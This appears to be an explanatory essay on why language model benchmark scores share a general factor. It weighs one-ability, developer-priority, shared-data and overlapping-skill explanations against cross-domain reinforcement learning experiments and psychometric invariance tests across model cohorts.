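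Precise measurement explains part of the factor's size. According to Ilić and Gignac, human tests typically correlate at 0.45 to 0.50, while their 12 language model tests correlated at 0.73. The model tests had a median reliability of 0.97, compared with 0.88 for the subtests of a standard intelligence test, or perhaps 0.75 to 0.80 in practice. Even if human reliability is only 0.75, Spearman's correction for unreliability raises the human correlation only to between 0.60 and 0.67. The model correlation rises to about 0.75, so some of the gap needs another explanation.

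### One ability, or many that developers pay for

Burnham's Epoch AI post on the component that separates Claude models from the rest describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs how well a model does at apparently unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and work on one does nothing for the others, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things.

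AlphaGo, which was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else, fits the contingent explanation. Early large language models fit the deep one, because training them to predict the next word of fairly unfiltered web text was enough to beat specialised systems on many language tasks.

Burnham points out that benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. The formula already used for LM Arena's categories, G² / (G² + S²), explains why. It applies directly to the deep world. In the contingent world, suppose a score depends on the developer's total budget, with standard deviation B, and on the priority it gives to that ability, with standard deviation P. The correlation between scores on two abilities is then B² / (B² + P²), which has the same form.

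If the factor reflects a real general ability, it stays strong as long as models differ much more in that ability than in anything else. It weakens if all the leading developers reach a similar level of general ability.

Under the contingent explanation, the factor is strongest when developers have different budgets but the same priorities. If the standard deviation of budgets is twice that of priorities, benchmarks correlate at 0.80, and PC1 explains 84% of the variance in a battery of five. If the two vary equally, the correlation falls to 0.50 and PC1's share to 60%. Either diverging priorities or converging budgets could cause this fall.

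Burnham sees the Claude component as some evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics without a similar effort there. He doubts that the evidence is strong, partly because the component was only borderline significant. He suggests that developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be better evidence, since they would need less of it if improvements carried over between tasks. But he adds that they could still be getting excellent generalisation from that data.

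If the contingent account is right, models will keep improving in all capabilities only while developers can afford to work on all of them. If budgets shrank, developers would have to choose which capabilities to work on, and the general factor would weaken if different developers chose different ones.

### Achievement from shared text

Ilić and Gignac discuss a third possibility, that the factor reflects achievement more than intelligence. They credit the argument to Gignac and Szodorai, who hold that intelligence tests need novel tasks, and that language models have learned from so much text that their scores may mostly reflect expertise. Ilić and Gignac leave the question open, although Krakauer describes them as having concluded that the factor reflects achievement.

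Ilić and Gignac also recall a challenge that the psychologist Douglas Detterman set in 2011, after IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. He proposed giving computers new intelligence tests at two levels. At the first, the makers could add data and algorithms to suit the tests. At the second, the system would have to rely on what it already had, and only success at this level would count as intelligence. Ilić and Gignac suggest that language models partly meet the second standard, since developers know not to train on the benchmarks, but they note that models often fail to apply what they have learned to new problems.

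Shared training text can create a general factor only if models learn different amounts from it, for example because some are larger or trained for longer. If they all learned the same things, their scores would have no differences to correlate. This explanation therefore predicts a strong factor while developers train on similar web text at different scales, and a weaker one as they turn to private data that differs between companies.

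Benchmark targeting has a similar effect. Krakauer notes that developers optimise models for known benchmarks, a feedback loop that human testing lacks. If developers all target the same benchmarks but some put in more effort, scores on those benchmarks will correlate strongly, even if the models have little in common on other tasks.

### Overlapping skills

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in the 1910s that a general factor can appear without any general ability. In his sampling theory, each test draws on many small, independent abilities, and two tests correlate because they use some of the same ones.

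In *g, a Statistical Myth*, Shalizi simulates 11 tests that each add up many independent abilities, between 1 and 500 from a shared pool of 500, plus up to 500 that no other test uses. Only three of the 2,766 abilities contributed to every test, yet a single factor described 48% of the variance in the scores of 1,000 simulated people, and the data passed a standard statistical check for having only one factor. Over a thousand repeats with new random draws, the factor described 29% of the variance on average. Shalizi does not offer the simulation as a realistic model of the mind, and notes that real intelligence tests fail the one-factor check that his simulated tests passed.

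For a language model, the pool might include following instructions, recalling facts, doing arithmetic and keeping track of a long problem. Suppose it contains N skills that vary equally across models, and each benchmark uses n of them at random. Two benchmarks share n²/N skills on average, and their correlation is the shared number divided by n, so

correlation = n / N

Benchmarks that each use 30% of the skills therefore correlate at about 0.3, and those that each use 80% correlate at about 0.8. This account predicts that long agentic tasks, which combine many skills, will strengthen the factor and narrow tests will weaken it. Replacing one kind of benchmark with the other would change the factor's strength over time even if the models stayed the same.

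In the mutualism model, which van der Maas and colleagues proposed for human intelligence, separate abilities help one another grow. In a simplified version with five skills, each skill starts with unrelated resources and ends up at those resources plus a fraction m of the combined level of the other four. PC1 explains 20% of the variance when the skills don't help one another (m = 0), 46% when m = 0.1, and 90% when m = 0.2, the same share as in Krakauer's five-benchmark battery.

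Language models do not develop as children do, but training in one domain can improve performance in others, which can also produce a general factor. On this explanation, the factor would weaken if developers moved to training that carries over less between domains.

| Explanation | What weakens the factor in later cohorts | Correlation of an unfamiliar skill with the factor | Effect of training in one domain |
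|---|---|---|---|
| One ability | Developers reach similar levels of general ability | High | Improves all domains |
| Many abilities, improved together | Priorities diverge, or budgets converge | Low | Improves that domain only |
| Shared text and targeting | Training data or targets diverge | Low | Little effect on unfamiliar material |
| Overlapping skills | Benchmarks share fewer skills, or skills help one another less | Depends on overlap | Improves related domains |

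### Tests that developers have not prepared for

Burnham proposes finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and has not leaked into training data, then checking how well it correlates with the general factor. A high correlation would favour the deep world. He sees two difficulties. Outsiders do not know what is in the training data, so they cannot tell what is unusual for a model. He also suspects that benchmarks get more attention when the best models do badly on them, which would make the well-known unusual benchmarks a biased sample.

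An evaluator can also introduce the opposite bias by discarding benchmarks that correlate weakly with the others, which makes the general factor look stronger. In Shalizi's first random example, dropping one of the five variables, which was only weakly related to the rest, raised the factor's share of the variance from 56% to 68%.

The nearest evidence comes from the psychology tasks in *CogBattery* and the strategy games in *GENSTRAT*. Their first factors were much weaker than those on the usual leaderboards, but scores on the *CogBattery* factor still rose with model size, so scale seems to improve performance on these tasks too. Neither study isolates the effect of novelty, because published text often describes psychology experiments and *GENSTRAT* tested few models.

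*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* proposes basic cognitive tasks meant to measure something other than the single factor behind its ten standard benchmarks.

### Training in one domain and testing in others

Reinforcement learning offers a more direct test. A model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. If one ability underlies all benchmark scores, training on logic problems should also raise scores in science and mathematics.

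In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 problems from one domain at a time. The table gives the gain on each test in percentage points.

| Training domain | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
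| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

The model improved at mathematics whatever domain it was trained on, but it improved at logic and puzzles mainly when trained on each directly. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had already seen so much mathematics in pre-training that almost any reasoning training elicited that knowledge.

The gain on GPQA, a science test, may only show that the model had learned to finish its answers properly. GPQA has four options per question, so guessing would score 25%. The model scored about 10% before training on mathematics, which suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer. After training it scored 19.6%, still below chance.

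Transfer rates like these can be converted into correlations between models. Suppose developers put unrelated amounts of effort into two domains, and effort in each also raises the other by a fraction, a or b, of what it does at home. The correlation is

r = (a + b) / √((1 + a²)(1 + b²))

Training on logic raised puzzle scores 13% as much as training on puzzles did, and training on puzzles raised logic scores 17% as much as training on logic did. These fractions give a correlation of 0.29. For mathematics and logic, the fractions are 94% and 12%, and the correlation is 0.77. Transfer can therefore produce strong correlations between some domains and weak ones between others, even without a single underlying ability.

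The formula assumes that the effects add up, but in this experiment they did not. A model trained only on science scored 38.3% on GPQA, and further training on mathematics cut this to 25.4%.

Larger comparisons also find uneven transfer. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu et al., 2025) compared 18 open-weight models with their versions from before reinforcement learning on 16 benchmarks. On average, accuracy rose 2.9 points in the domains the models had trained on and fell 3.2 points elsewhere. The average fall came from three models that lost more than 20 points each; the other 15 gained an average of 1.3 points outside their training domains.

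If the deep explanation is right, the models that gained most in their own training domain should also have gained most elsewhere. Across the 18 models, the correlation between the two changes is only 0.08. For example, two sizes of the same model both gained at least 25 points in their training domain, but elsewhere the smaller lost 23 points and the larger gained 24.

Training on either mathematics or code improved scores on the other. Models trained only on code gained 9.5 points on code and 15.4 on mathematics, while models trained on mathematics, code or both did slightly worse on law, finance and medicine. Hu and colleagues attribute the shared gains to similar patterns of reasoning, which fits the overlapping-skills account. However, their models had at most 32 billion parameters, so the largest commercial models may behave differently.

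Other results partly agree. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports that training in other domains improved mathematics, code and science but did little for logic, simulation and questions about tables. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that mathematics training helped with puzzles but often harmed coding, the reverse of what Hu and colleagues found for coding. Supervised training, in which a model imitates worked examples, may transfer even less. In *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026), models fine-tuned on mathematics failed at code and vice versa, though some of them had not been pre-trained.

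The best evidence for broad transfer comes from agents. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 122 billion parameters on 363 tasks such as working with spreadsheets, calendars and web browsers. None of the tasks involved software engineering, but the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests the ability to fix real code, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. It also ran formal tests of its code in 73% of attempts, up from 38%, so it may have learned a general habit of checking its work.

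With 731 tasks, the gain is about 2.6 standard errors, so the choice of tasks is unlikely to explain it. But there was only one training run. The model also imitated 3,000 successful attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6, before reinforcement learning, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. The researchers also work for Surge AI, which sells training data.

Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, propose that reinforcement learning mainly teaches agents how to combine skills they already have, for example by checking results or abandoning a failing approach. Predictions of which attempts would succeed scored 0.74 when based on patterns of behaviour and about 0.55 when based on the presence of individual skills, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If agentic benchmarks all reward the same habits, they should correlate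 strongly with one another, but not necessarily with tests of knowledge.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports a related result for a model that predicts how a computer environment will respond to an agent's actions. Training only on command-line data raised the model's score by 14.2 points on command-line tasks, 11.5 on software engineering, 11.8 on search and 5.0 on tool calls. The gains appeared within ten training steps, so the model may partly have been learning the form of the task.

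Overlapping skills, with pre-training supplying much of what the domains share, explain these experiments better than a single ability or fully separate ones, neither of which fits the results. If reinforcement learning on specialised tasks accounts for a growing part of training, the general factor should be weaker in later cohorts, except among domains that share habits or reasoning patterns, or where developers all train on the same things.

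### The human precedent

The fall Krakauer reports resembles a pattern proposed in psychology. Under the differentiation hypothesis, abilities become more distinct as overall ability rises, so the general factor is weaker among more able people. Detterman and Daniel reported in 1989 that mental tests correlate most highly in groups with low IQs. For language models, the hypothesis would predict a weaker factor in each more capable cohort.

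Comparing strong and weak models on leaderboards does not settle this, because selecting models by score weakens the factor on its own. Also, the factor in Sha and Zhao's data did not weaken steadily as models improved.

The Flynn effect, the rise in intelligence test scores across generations in many countries during the twentieth century, is a closer parallel to model cohorts. The gains were usually larger on abstract reasoning than on vocabulary or arithmetic. If only general ability had risen, scores on each test would have risen in proportion to the test's loading on the general factor. The uneven gains are therefore a reason to ask whether the relationships between abilities changed as well as the average.

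Answering that requires giving the same tests to two generations and comparing the factor in each. The comparison is valid only if the tests measure the same thing in the same way in both generations, a condition called measurement invariance. Suppose that

score = intercept + loading × general ability + specific part

Researchers usually check invariance in four steps. They check whether the same tests load on the same factors in both groups, then whether the loadings are equal, then the intercepts, and finally the variances of the specific parts. If the intercepts differ, people of equal ability from different generations would get different scores on average.

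These checks can distinguish two reasons for a weaker factor. The fall in Krakauer's correlations between Periods 2 and 3 could simply mean that models had become more alike in general ability. But if general ability varied as much as before, the variance specific to individual tests must have more than tripled, because of specialisation or noise. Both explanations produce the same correlations, so an analyst needs the original scores and tests that behave the same way in both periods.

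Benchmarks often fail these conditions. Questions that leak into training data raise the intercept, because later models score higher without being more able. Saturation lowers the loading, because extra ability no longer adds to the score. When evaluators replace a benchmark, there is nothing to compare. Krakauer calls this replacement the moving battery. Benchmarks are replaced within months, whereas human intelligence tests usually last a decade or more.

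Publishers of human tests can also have one group take both the old and new versions. Evaluators can do the same with models, but few benchmarks suit both old and new models, and developers withdraw many commercial models. Small samples are another obstacle, since invariance tests usually need a few hundred people per group and Krakauer's cohorts have at most eight models.

The most practical solution would be a private test battery with questions ranging from very easy to very hard. Evaluators would keep the questions fixed and run them on open-weight models from every year. These models remain available after their developers replace them, so evaluators could test models from 2020 and 2026 under the same conditions.
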